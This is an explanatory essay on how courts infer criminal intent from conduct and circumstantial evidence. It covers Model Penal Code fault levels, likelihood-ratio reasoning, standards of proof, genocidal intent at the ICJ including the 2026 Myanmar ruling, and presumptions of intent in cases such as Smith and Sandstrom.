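# Inferring criminal intent from conduct and circumstantial evidence

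## What must a prosecutor prove about a defendant's mind?

In the United States, England and Wales, Canada and Australia, most serious crimes have two parts, and a prosecutor must prove both. One is the guilty act (actus reus), such as causing a death. The other is mens rea, the mental state that the definition of the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Because courts cannot observe a defendant's mind, judges and jurors infer what the defendant intended or knew from what the defendant did and said, and from the circumstances.

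When a driver hits and kills a pedestrian, the crime depends on the driver's state of mind, even though film of the impact might look much the same in each case. He may have recognized a neighbor he hated and steered at him, wanting him dead. He may have been fleeing a robbery and driven at a stranger who blocked the only way out, certain that the stranger would die but wishing that the road were clear. He may have been late for work and sped through a crowd despite realizing that he might hit someone. Or he may have been reading his phone and never noticed that anyone was in the road.

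The examples of the hated neighbor and the getaway driver are adapted from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), which FindLaw reprints. Charles Borden's sentence depended on the difference between mental states. He had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried at most ten years in prison. A federal statute raises the sentence to at least fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and one of Borden's was for reckless assault. The statute refers to force "against the person of another". Kagan reasoned that both the man who aims at his neighbor and the getaway driver direct force at a person, whereas someone who is merely reckless does not. A fifth justice reached the same result through different reasoning, and Borden won.

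### Four levels of fault

The usual American terms for these differences come from the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code written for state legislatures to adopt. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, completed it in 1962. According to the legal scholar England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, the Code has had its greatest influence through its provisions on mental states. New Hampshire has enacted the four levels under the Code's names (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).

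The definitions in the UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* selection depend on whether they apply to a person's conduct, the surrounding circumstances or a result. The definitions for a result, such as a death, are given below with the nearest English terms.

| What the driver did | Model Penal Code | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|
| Steered at the neighbor to kill him | Purpose: causing the death was his "conscious object" | Direct intention |
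| Drove on, certain that the stranger would die | Knowledge: he was aware that death was "practically certain" | Oblique intention |
| Sped through the crowd, aware of the danger | Recklessness: he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Recklessness |
| Read his phone and noticed nobody | Negligence: he should have been aware of such a risk | Negligence, which must be gross for manslaughter |

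Under the Code, a purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a reckless one is ordinarily manslaughter, and a negligent one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide.

Recklessness does not require that harm be likely. Speeding through a crowded area can qualify, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Borden*, even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%. Reckless and negligent drivers both depart grossly from the care that the law expects, but only the reckless driver has noticed the risk. A prosecutor can therefore prove negligence without showing what the driver was thinking. The other three levels are harder to prove because they require a finding about what the driver actually wanted, knew or noticed.

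Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Someone who acts purposely also meets a requirement of knowledge, and someone who acts knowingly meets a requirement of recklessness. If a statute names no mental state, the Code ordinarily requires at least recklessness, though it exempts some offenses, mostly minor ones, from any mental requirement. Before any question of mental state arises, the Code requires a voluntary act. If a driver's arm jerks the wheel in a convulsion, that movement is not a voluntary act.

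A single crime can require a mental state about several facts. Receiving stolen goods involves taking the goods, which few defendants deny, and knowing that they are stolen, which many deny. On such questions, English law distinguishes between knowledge, belief and suspicion. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a handbook for trial judges, a person knows that goods are stolen if the goods are stolen and the person is sure of it. A person believes it if they realize that theft is the only reasonable explanation. Someone who merely thinks theft is a real possibility suspects it, and suspicion is not enough to convict a person of handling stolen goods.

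Of these terms, "intent" has the least stable meaning. The Code treats "intentionally" as a synonym for "purposely", and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* uses "intentionally" where the Code uses "purposely". The Third Circuit's *Mental States* (2021), a chapter of model jury instructions for federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, defines acting intentionally as either consciously desiring a result or knowing that it is practically certain. The getaway driver therefore kills intentionally under the federal instruction but only knowingly under the Code. Crump, in a law review article on the many meanings of intent, found definitions looser than either, some of them surprisingly vague. Whether evidence proves intent therefore depends on which kind of intent the crime requires.

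### Intention, desire and motive

The law mostly distinguishes between intention, desire and motive, which people blur in ordinary speech. The standard English illustration comes from Lord Bridge in *Regina v. Moloney*, a 1985 appeal in which the House of Lords replaced a murder verdict with one of manslaughter. A man at London Airport boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. He intends to travel to Manchester, although it is the last place he wants to be, and his motive is to escape someone who is chasing him. In a later judgment, available on Legal Tools, the Court of Appeal added that the man does want to go in one sense, since he boards voluntarily and his desire to leave London outweighs his desire to avoid Manchester.

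That sense of "want" helps with an apparent conflict, because the U.S. Supreme Court defines purpose as consciously desiring a result. The desire need not be a warm one. Imagine a driver who runs down an uncle he is fond of in order to inherit a house. He may grieve sincerely, but the death is a step in his plan, and if the uncle survives the plan has failed. The getaway driver's plan succeeds just as well if the stranger jumps clear. Asking whether the person would have failed had the result not come about is a fair working test for telling purpose from knowledge. (By that test the man on the Manchester plane is nearer to knowledge, since a diversion to Leeds would suit him equally well. English judges call it intention all the same.)

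Motive is the reason behind an intention, such as the desire for a house, hatred, or the wish to get away. It is not usually part of the definition of a crime. Under the Third Circuit's instruction, a bad motive alone does not establish guilt and a good one does not establish innocence, although evidence of motive may help jurors find intent. The same motive, such as financial gain, can lead one person to work overtime and another to commit fraud.

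The psychologists Malle and Nelson (2003) argued that mens rea would be clearer if the law replaced its "bewildering variety" of concepts with ones built on the distinctions ordinary people already draw between desire, belief and intention. That might make the law clearer, but a juror who understood the distinctions would still have to determine which mental state the defendant had.

### Why the proof is nearly always indirect

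Lawyers divide evidence into direct and circumstantial. Direct evidence establishes a fact if the jury believes it, while circumstantial evidence also requires the jury to draw an inference. The same testimony can be both. For example, a bystander who saw a car mount the pavement gives direct evidence of the car's path and circumstantial evidence of the driver's intent.

No bystander can give direct evidence of a defendant's aim. The New Jersey Courts' *State of Mind* (1993), a model charge to jurors, says that mental states "cannot be seen", so the prosecution need not produce a witness to testify to what the defendant was thinking. An American textbook chapter, Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Inference of General Intent* (2015), identifies one ordinary exception, the defendant's confession, but the Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to force anyone to confess.

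Even a confession requires jurors to make an inference about intent, though often an easy one. If the driver tells the police "I meant to hit him", then before relying on the statement jurors must accept that he was sincere, that he remembers his state of mind correctly and that he did not just mean he should have been able to avoid hitting him. People in shock sometimes blame themselves, and some people confess to protect somebody else.

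The mental state a prosecutor must prove may be very specific. In *State v. Francis*, a 2005 decision on Hall Approved, a Connecticut appeal court held that jurors could find that a man with cocaine intended to sell it at one particular street intersection near a school. The court described state of mind as often "the most elusive element" of a crime. Prosecutors must still prove it, as a federal appeals court stressed in *U.S. v. Bright*, on vLex, a case about possessing stolen goods. The court wrote that circumstantial evidence may be enough to prove that the defendant knew, but that a negligent or foolish person is not a criminal where the crime requires criminal intent.

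Some philosophers reject the idea that intention is hidden and that others have to reconstruct it. The book chapter *Intention, Action and States of Mind* finds this idea in many jurists' comments on proof and traces it to dualism, the doctrine that a person is a physical body joined to a private, non-physical mind. A critic of dualism can reply that when we watch a driver turn his car to follow a fleeing man, we see an attack directly rather than deducing one from the car's movement. That seems true to experience, but it makes less difference in court than one might expect. People who think they see an attack are sometimes wrong, for example because the driver pressed the wrong pedal, and the jury still needs some way to tell.

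### From conduct to mental state

Jurors bring their everyday way of inferring intent to court. Malle and Nelson describe the tendency to infer mental states as natural to humans, like language. A Massachusetts model instruction, *Intent* (2009), openly relies on this tendency. It tells jurors that nobody can look into another person's mind, "but in our everyday affairs" we often judge states of mind from actions. As a rule of thumb, it adds that a person ordinarily intends the natural and probable consequences of intentional acts.

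"Ordinarily" carries the argument there. Every inference from conduct to a mental state has the same form, whether or not anyone spells it out:

- **Proved conduct:** the driver turned toward the pedestrian and accelerated.
- **Generalization:** people who turn toward a pedestrian and accelerate usually mean to hit him.
- **Conclusion:** this driver probably meant to hit him.

Witnesses and instruments provide evidence of the conduct, but the generalization that links it to intent usually comes from the jurors' own experience, and often nobody states it. A defendant can deny the conduct. He can also admit it but challenge the generalization, by showing that people do such things for innocent reasons more often than the jury supposes. Or he can accept the generalization but argue that he is an exception. A driver, for example, might say he was new to the car and confused the pedals. Arguments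 based on flight from the scene, lies to the police or the purchase of a weapon rely on different generalizations, and each argument is weaker the less often its generalization holds.

### How much a piece of evidence proves

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the rival hypothesis is true.

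$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence if hypothesis A is true})}{P(\text{evidence if hypothesis B is true})}$$

In the earlier car example, hypothesis A is that the driver meant to hit the pedestrian, and hypothesis B is that he was not paying attention. The car's data recorder shows that he accelerated in the last second. If, to use invented numbers, 60 of every 100 drivers who mean to hit someone accelerate then, but only 3 of every 100 inattentive drivers do, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20.

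The ratio of 20 multiplies the prior odds, so it does not by itself make the odds 20 to 1 that the driver meant to kill. If the other evidence put the odds of a deliberate killing at 1 to 10, the recorder evidence raises them to 20 to 10, or 2 to 1. That is a probability of about 67%, which leaves about one chance in three that the driver was inattentive.

Suppose that after the crash the driver stood beside his car, blank-faced, and said nothing to anyone. If 30 of every 100 deliberate killers behave that way, and so do 30 of every 100 drivers who have just killed someone by accident and are in shock, the likelihood ratio is 1, and odds of 1 to 10 stay at 1 to 10. His reaction is therefore no evidence of whether he killed deliberately, however sinister a prosecutor makes it sound. Inferring guilt from his calm requires knowing how often innocent people are strangely calm, which is easy to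 overlook, as well as how often killers are.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which mental states it must distinguish. A getaway driver who knows that he will kill the man in his path may accelerate just as readily as one who wants him dead. The recorder reading that counted so heavily against inattention is therefore about equally likely under purpose and knowledge, a ratio of about 1. A prosecutor needs another kind of evidence to distinguish the two, such as a history between driver and victim. This helps explain why the Supreme Court, in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), as quoted by Ballotpedia, called purpose the most culpable mental state "and the hardest to prove".

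Hardly anyone has counted how drivers of each kind behave, and courts do not ordinarily ask jurors to make this calculation. The judge explains which mental state the crime requires, and the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides as a question of fact whether the defendant had it at the time of the act. The prosecution must prove the mental state beyond a reasonable doubt under the Third Circuit's instructions, and in England it must make the jury sure of it.

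## When is indirect evidence enough to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt?

The U.S. Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including any required state of mind. The Supreme Court established this rule in *In re Winship* (1970), which involved a twelve-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's purse. A New York judge had found against him on the civil standard, which requires only that a fact be more likely than not, and conceded that the criminal standard might have produced a different result. The Court held that the government must prove "every fact necessary to constitute the crime" beyond a reasonable doubt. If theft requires an intent to keep the money, jurors who are sure that a defendant took it but reasonably doubt that he meant to keep it must acquit him of theft.

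*Winship* left open how an appeal court could tell whether a jury had enough evidence to be that sure. The Supreme Court answered in *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979). James Jackson had shot Mary Cole, a jail employee who had befriended him while he was a prisoner. He admitted the shooting, so his conviction for first-degree murder depended on whether he had intended to kill her, and no witness had seen what happened. Jackson said that she came at him with a knife, that he fired warning shots into the ground and reloaded, and that the gun went off as they struggled. He also argued that he had been too drunk to form that intent.

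Viewing the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution, the Court asked whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and decided that one could. Jackson had reloaded, which takes time and some thought, and then shot Cole twice at close range. Afterwards he had driven her car to North Carolina without mishap, which is hard to reconcile with extreme drunkenness.

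This test is stricter than the one it replaced, under which a conviction stood if there was any evidence for each element. It is still lenient, because appeal judges do not ask whether they would have convicted. In *Coleman v. Johnson* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated a man's conviction as an accomplice to murder, which a lower court had overturned because it thought the evidence that he shared the gunman's intent to kill was speculative. The justices explained that a verdict fails only if it falls below "the threshold of bare rationality". So when an American appeal court upholds a finding of intent, it has decided that a reasonable person could draw the inference, not that the inference is correct.

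### Must the evidence exclude every innocent explanation?

English judges once gave jurors a formula that sounds more demanding than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Hodge's Case* (1838), a murder trial without an eyewitness, Baron Alderson told the jury that the circumstances had to be consistent with the prisoner's guilt and inconsistent with any other rational conclusion. He warned that people enjoy fitting circumstances together, and that the more ingenious they are, the more readily they supply a missing fact.

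In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges need not tell jurors that circumstantial evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis other than guilt. The government had inferred that the Hollands, a married couple, were evading tax because their wealth had grown by much more than their reported income could explain. The Court reasoned that eyewitnesses and inferences can both be mistaken, so jurors have to weigh the chance of error with either kind of evidence. It concluded that once a judge has properly explained reasonable doubt, an extra warning about circumstantial evidence is "confusing and incorrect". It also held that jurors could infer willfulness from the couple's consistent underreporting and incomplete books. The House of Lords likewise declined to make the warning compulsory in England in 1973, though Australian judges customarily still give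 it when the prosecution's case is mainly circumstantial.

The Supreme Court of Canada instead confined Alderson's formula to the question of whether the defendant did the act. It thought, in *Mitchell v. The Queen* (1964), that only the defendant's own words could ever prove intent so completely. In *R v. Villaroman* (2016), Oswald Villaroman had taken his laptop to a repair shop, where a technician found child pornography on it. The prosecution had to prove that Villaroman knew what the files were. Justice Thomas Cromwell wrote that it will generally help jurors to be told that guilt must be the only reasonable inference from circumstantial evidence. An innocent explanation can rest on a gap in the evidence rather than on proved facts, but the prosecution does not have to disprove every fanciful conjecture. The Court restored the trial judge's finding of guilt, which an appeal court had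 set aside.

*Holland* and *Villaroman* differ less than they appear to. If an innocent explanation is reasonable, a doubt based on it is reasonable too, and the prosecution should lose under either. But the Canadian wording in *Villaroman* has a practical advantage because it directs jurors to look for another explanation. Alderson worried about people who already have a satisfying story about what a defendant intended, and an instruction on reasonable doubt alone does not tell them to consider a different one.

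### Combining clues

Most circumstantial cases rest on several clues, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose a shopkeeper buys a box of phones that turn out to be stolen, and the jury must decide whether he knew. At first, the jurors put the odds that he knew at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. They then learn that he paid a fifth of the trade price, that the seller gave him no receipt and that the two met in a lay-by at midnight. Suppose these clues have likelihood ratios of 5, 4 and 3 (the numbers are invented).

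The low price by itself would raise the odds to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%. If the clues are independent, the jurors can multiply all three ratios:

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 5\times 4\times 3 = 15$$

Odds of 15 to 1 are a probability of about 94%. "Independent" here means that among shopkeepers who know their phones are stolen, those who paid very little are no more likely than the rest to lack a receipt, and that the same is true among shopkeepers who do not know.

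That condition often fails. Perhaps nobody who sells phones so cheaply gives receipts, whether the phones are stolen or come from a bankrupt shop. Once the jurors know the price, the missing receipt tells them nothing new, and its ratio falls from 4 to 1:

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 5\times 1\times 3 = 3.75$$

The probability of guilt is now 79%. The chance that the shopkeeper is innocent has risen from one in sixteen to more than one in five, although the three suspicious facts are the same. A defense lawyer therefore has good reason to look for one innocent circumstance that would produce several of the clues together, such as a liquidator in a hurry.

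In *R v. Exall* (1866), Chief Baron Pollock compared circumstantial evidence to a rope whose cords together hold a weight that none could hold alone. Jurors need not be sure that each clue points to guilt, as long as they are sure of guilt after considering all the clues together. Some arguments are more like a chain. If the only evidence of the shopkeeper's knowledge were a police circular about stolen phones, the argument would fail unless he had read it. The High Court of Australia held in *Shepherd v. The Queen* (1990) that jurors must be sure of any such indispensable link before they rely on it.

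### How sure is sure enough?

Courts generally refuse to say whether 94% is enough to convict the shopkeeper. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction after the trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt might be at about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The court called the standard inherently qualitative.

Decision theorists derive a number from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is $k$ times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting only when the probability of guilt exceeds

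$$p^{*}=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means $k=10$, the threshold is about 91% and the shopkeeper is convicted. If a wrongful conviction is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 99% and he goes free. The formula does not determine $k$, and people disagree about what it should be.

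Judges who agree to name a figure usually choose one close to Blackstone's. In McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982), 171 federal judges gave an average of about 90%. But individual judges vary widely. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled his colleagues in a New York federal court for *United States v. Fatico* (1978), their answers ranged from 76% to 95%. Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) suggests that jurors distinguish between the criminal and civil standards less sharply than judges do.

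These figures are uncertain because the threshold a person seems to hold depends partly on how researchers measure it (Dhami, 2008). Someone who answers "90%" in a questionnaire also might not convict at 90% and acquit at 89%. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) looked at verdicts instead, and their results are awkward for courts that insist on defining the standard of proof only in words. Their mock jurors decided much the same way whichever legal definition they read, but became less willing to find against a defendant when the researchers stated the standard as 71% or 91% instead of 51%.

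### Why people resist bare statistics

People are sometimes unwilling to convict even when the probability of guilt exceeds the threshold they name for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The legal scholar Charles Nesson (1979) imagined a prison yard in which 24 of 25 prisoners join in killing a guard while one hides. If prosecutors charge one of the prisoners at random, the probability that he took part is 96%. Few people would convict him, even though most judges set the threshold for reasonable doubt lower than that.

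Wells (1992), in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*, tested this reluctance with a civil case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog. Some participants learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses in the area. Others heard from a witness who identified a Blue Bus and was right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a Blue Bus was responsible at around 80%, well over the civil standard. Yet most participants given the traffic figures would not hold the company liable, while most of those who heard from the witness would.

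Wells proposed that people want evidence that depends on the fact in dispute. If the bus had been gray, the witness would probably have said so, but the company's share of the traffic would be 80% whichever bus hit the dog. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) reproduced the effect but thought this explanation was incomplete. They argued that people are reluctant to hold a defendant responsible when they can easily picture events in which the defendant is not responsible, and that traffic figures make it very easy to picture a gray bus hitting the dog.

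A statistic might show that 96% of people caught with a certain quantity of cocaine intend to sell it. That figure would be the same whether or not this defendant intended to, so it resembles the bus company's market share. A set of scales and a list of customers in his bag are different, because he would probably not be carrying them if the drug were for his own use. But the scales count against him only because of a generalization about who carries scales, which is also a kind of statistic, though nobody states it as a percentage. Jurors may be more comfortable with the inference from the scales partly because they don't see its error rate.

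In *Seeing Is Believing*, Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) found that participants were less willing to hold someone liable when the evidence required an inference than when it recorded the wrong directly, even if both kinds of evidence were equally reliable. For example, they compared a camera that measures a driver's speed with a pair of cameras that show how long the car took between two points. Because proof of intent nearly always requires an inference, this bias could help defendants who dispute intent. That is a guess, however, because the experiments dealt mostly with what people had done, and people infer intentions so habitually that they may not notice they are making an inference.

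### Probabilities or explanations?

Results like these have encouraged some scholars to deny that legal proof is about crossing a probability threshold. The American evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo developed the main alternative, most fully in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019). On their account, jurors compare explanations. In a civil case, the side with the more plausible explanation wins. In a criminal case, jurors should convict if there is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that includes innocence. This test is close to what Alderson told the jury in 1838. Their account also fits psychologists' finding that jurors organize evidence into stories.

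Allen and Pardo's best-known argument against thresholds is the conjunction problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had pressed in the 1970s. Judges tell jurors to convict if the prosecution has proved each element of the crime. Suppose the threshold is 95%, the crime has three independent elements and jurors are exactly 95% sure of each. They convict, but the probability that all three are true is

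$$0.95\times0.95\times0.95\approx 0.86$$

So they have followed their instructions and convicted someone who is, by their own estimate, less likely to be guilty than the law requires.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole crime. Jurors would then have to be about 98% sure of each of the three elements, and surer still for a crime with six. Allen and Pardo object that no judge instructs jurors this way and that the difficulty of proving a crime should not depend on how many parts the legislature divided it into. A defender of probability can accept the first point and say that the instructions are badly worded, since few people would accept 86% as enough to convict someone because the statute had three elements.

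Another reply is that elements are rarely independent. Schwartz and Sober (2017) stressed that the correct calculation multiplies the probability of one element by the probability of the next given the first, which is often close to 1. For example, the shopkeeper can't know that the phones are stolen unless they are, so anyone who is 95% sure that he knew must be at least 95% sure that they were stolen. The combined probability therefore falls less below 95% than simple multiplication suggests, though it may still fall somewhat.

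Comparing whole explanations avoids the multiplication but does not remove the risk it measures, because an explanation containing three claims can still be wrong about any of them. Critics also ask how plausibility differs from probability. Allen and Pardo answer that probability is only one input to plausibility, which also depends on how coherent and simple an explanation is, how much of the evidence it covers, and how well it fits what jurors know of the world. They probably describe how juries deliberate better than their opponents do. Their account is less helpful for catching mistakes like counting the missing receipt twice, because a duplicated clue makes a story feel more complete.

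### Genocide

Genocidal intent is probably the hardest kind to prove by inference. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, committed with intent to destroy all or part of that group. An army that massacres villagers purely to drive the rest across a border commits grave crimes, but it lacks that intent. The evidence therefore has to show that the aim was destruction rather than expulsion, even though the two aims can produce very similar conduct. Governments rarely announce which aim they have, as the legal commentator David Allen Green points out in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*.

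The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears genocide claims between states, cannot convict anyone, but it requires "fully conclusive" evidence. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers this standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond a reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the ICJ held that it would infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if that was "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn", and Croatia's claim failed. In Bosnia's earlier case, only the Srebrenica massacre had met the standard, and the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish the genocide rather than for committing it (Martin, *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, 2026).

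Critics say that this makes genocide nearly impossible to prove, because mass violence almost always serves some further aim, such as seizing land or taking revenge, and an accused state can always name one. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes the Court's rules as "structurally designed" to make such findings rare. Defenders can answer that genocide is an exceptionally serious accusation and that the law already has other names, including crimes against humanity, for atrocities committed without the intent to destroy a group. The strength of the complaint depends on whether a further aim counts as an alternative to genocidal intent or can exist alongside it.

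On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. The Court had never before found that a state had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted estimates that at least 10,000 people died and that the operations partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

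The judges kept the test that genocidal intent must be the "only reasonable inference", but clarified that it need not be the only intent. According to Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026), the majority and the dissenters agreed on this distinction. Someone can intend both to expel most of a people and to destroy a substantial part of it. Evidence of a plan to expel the Rohingya therefore defeats the inference of genocidal intent only if expulsion could reasonably explain the conduct without any intent to destroy.

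In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the majority grouped the evidence under four headings: the general context of discrimination and hate speech, the selective targeting of Rohingya, acts such as sexual violence and attacks on children that struck at the group's foundations, and the systematic nature and scale of the violence. It then considered other explanations, including Myanmar's argument that it had been fighting an armed group that attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that those attacks took place but found many features of Myanmar's operations inconsistent with counterinsurgency.

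Expulsion was much harder to rule out. The Court found that soldiers systematically shot at Rohingya who were already running away, and Green argues that a policy of ethnic cleansing would not explain this. The shooting is the better evidence, since an army that only wants people gone has less reason to kill them as they flee, although it might do so to frighten others into leaving. Green also relies on the organized replacement of Rohingya villages with security bases and homes for other ethnic groups. This seems weaker evidence against expulsion, because a government that only wanted to expel the Rohingya would build on their land too. In the terms used for the shopkeeper's phones, the rebuilding has a high likelihood ratio against counterinsurgency, but its ratio between destruction and expulsion is close to 1.

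The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation, and so that the test was not met. Milanovic, again on EJIL: Talk!, regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole, but sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority kept the old test in name while assessing the evidence more flexibly. For example, Theilen (2026), in *Kontext Als Absicht*, notes that in 2015 the Court declined to debate the political and historical origins of the events in Croatia, whereas in 2026 it counted general context toward intent. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

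The judgment is final. Myanmar's government called it unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026) and has two years to tell the Court what restitution it has made and what compensation it proposes. The ICJ will have to apply the same test in South Africa's pending case against Israel over Gaza. Most of the deaths there, unlike in Myanmar, occurred during hostilities, which makes a military explanation harder to exclude.

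## Does causing a predictable result show that it was intended?

Prosecutors often argue that a defendant must have intended a result because anyone could have foreseen it. Judges long expressed this argument as the maxim that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. The maxim is often right as a generalization, but judges in England and the United States have sometimes treated it as a rule of law, which would oblige jurors to find intent even if they doubted that the defendant had it.

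*DPP v Smith* (1961) is the best-known English example. A London policeman told Jim Smith to stop a car that had stolen goods in it. Smith accelerated with the policeman clinging to the car, and the policeman fell into the path of oncoming traffic and died. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and Smith said that he had only wanted to shake the man off. The argument that he nevertheless intended serious injury has four steps, each of which can fail:

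1. An ordinary person would foresee that a man clinging to an accelerating car will be badly hurt. (Jurors judge this knowing that he died, which can make the danger seem more obvious than it was.)
2. Smith was an ordinary person. (Some defendants are very young, mentally impaired or unaware of a fact that makes the act dangerous.)
3. Smith therefore foresaw the injury. (Ordinary people often overlook things that they would have noticed with a moment's thought, especially when they are trying to escape.)
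4. Smith therefore intended the injury. (A runner who wears new shoes for a marathon may foresee blisters, but she does not run in order to get them. Jurors may miss this gap because people tend to read bad side effects as intended.)

Conduct can therefore be good evidence of foresight but poor evidence of purpose. Nobody can aim at a result that has not crossed his mind, so the probability that he aimed at it is

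$$P(\text{aimed at it})=P(\text{foresaw it})\times P(\text{aimed at it, if he foresaw it})$$

To take some invented numbers, suppose that 80 of every 100 drivers in Smith's position would realize that they were about to injure the policeman badly, and that a quarter of those 80 would want to. The probability that such a driver aimed at serious injury is then only 20%. If 99% of people who shoot someone in the chest from a yard away foresee serious injury, and 95% of those want it, the probability for them is about 94%. Most of the difference comes from how many of the people who foresee the injury also want it. The driver has an obvious reason to accelerate other than to injure the policeman, whereas few people have any reason to shoot someone in the chest except to wound or kill him. So when jurors infer a purpose from a predictable result, they should ask what else the act might have been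 for.

The House of Lords, then England's highest court, restored Smith's murder conviction, which a lower court had reduced to manslaughter. Its later decision in *R v Woollin* (1998) summarized the ruling. Foreseeing that death or serious injury was likely was enough for murder, and the law deemed Smith to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen. What Smith himself had foreseen therefore didn't matter, and he would have been guilty of murder even if he had been too frightened to think about the policeman at all.

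After severe criticism of *Smith*, Parliament reversed its effect in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Under section 8, a jury is not bound to infer that a person intended or foresaw a result "by reason only of its being a natural and probable consequence" of the person's actions. Jurors must decide from all the evidence what the defendant actually intended or foresaw. They can still reason that a danger was so obvious that the defendant must have seen it, but they must weigh that inference against evidence such as a head injury or a sincere attempt to steer away from other cars.

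### When can an American judge tell jurors to presume intent?

American courts reached a similar position through the Constitution. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a scrap dealer who had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge ruled that the act itself raised a presumption of criminal intent. The Supreme Court reasoned that a presumption which no testimony could overcome would "effectively eliminate intent as an ingredient of the offense".

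*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) applied the same reasoning to companies accused of fixing prices. The trial judge had told jurors that the law presumed the companies intended to fix prices if their exchanges of price information had that effect. The Supreme Court accepted that jurors might infer what the companies knew from an effect on prices, but held that jurors must be free to consider other evidence and reject the inference.

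Both cases concerned federal crimes. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the Constitution also restricts what state judges can tell jurors. David Sandstrom had confessed to killing Annie Jessen, and Montana charged him with deliberate homicide, which required that he had killed her "purposely or knowingly". His lawyer admitted the killing but argued that, because of a personality disorder made worse by alcohol, Sandstrom had not acted purposely or knowingly. Intent was therefore the only issue in dispute when the judge told jurors that the law presumes a person to intend "the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". They found Sandstrom guilty, and the judge sentenced him to 100 years in prison.

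The Supreme Court considered four ways in which a juror might have understood that sentence.

| Possible meaning | What jurors do once they find that Sandstrom killed voluntarily and that death was an ordinary consequence | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive inference | They may find intent, but need not | Constitutional, according to a concurring opinion |
| Mandatory, unless there is some contrary evidence | They must find intent unless the defense produces some evidence against it | Not decided |
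| Mandatory, unless the defendant proves otherwise | They must find intent unless Sandstrom persuades them that he lacked it | Unconstitutional |
| Conclusive | They must find intent whatever the other evidence | Unconstitutional |

Montana's highest court had said that Sandstrom needed only to produce some evidence against the presumption. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the issue was how a reasonable juror could have understood the instruction. Nobody had told Sandstrom's jurors that they could reject the presumption or that evidence could rebut it. The Court also noted that Montana's own rules of evidence required a party to overcome such a presumption by a preponderance of the evidence, so even lawyers could read the instruction as putting the burden of proof on the defendant.

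The trial judge had also told the jurors that the state must prove purpose or knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court did not think this solved the problem, because jurors could have believed that the state could use the presumption to meet that burden. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but doubted that these jurors had noticed the difference between "infer" and "presume". His skepticism is reasonable, because most people do not use the two words as precisely as lawyers do, and jurors do not explain which meaning they adopted.

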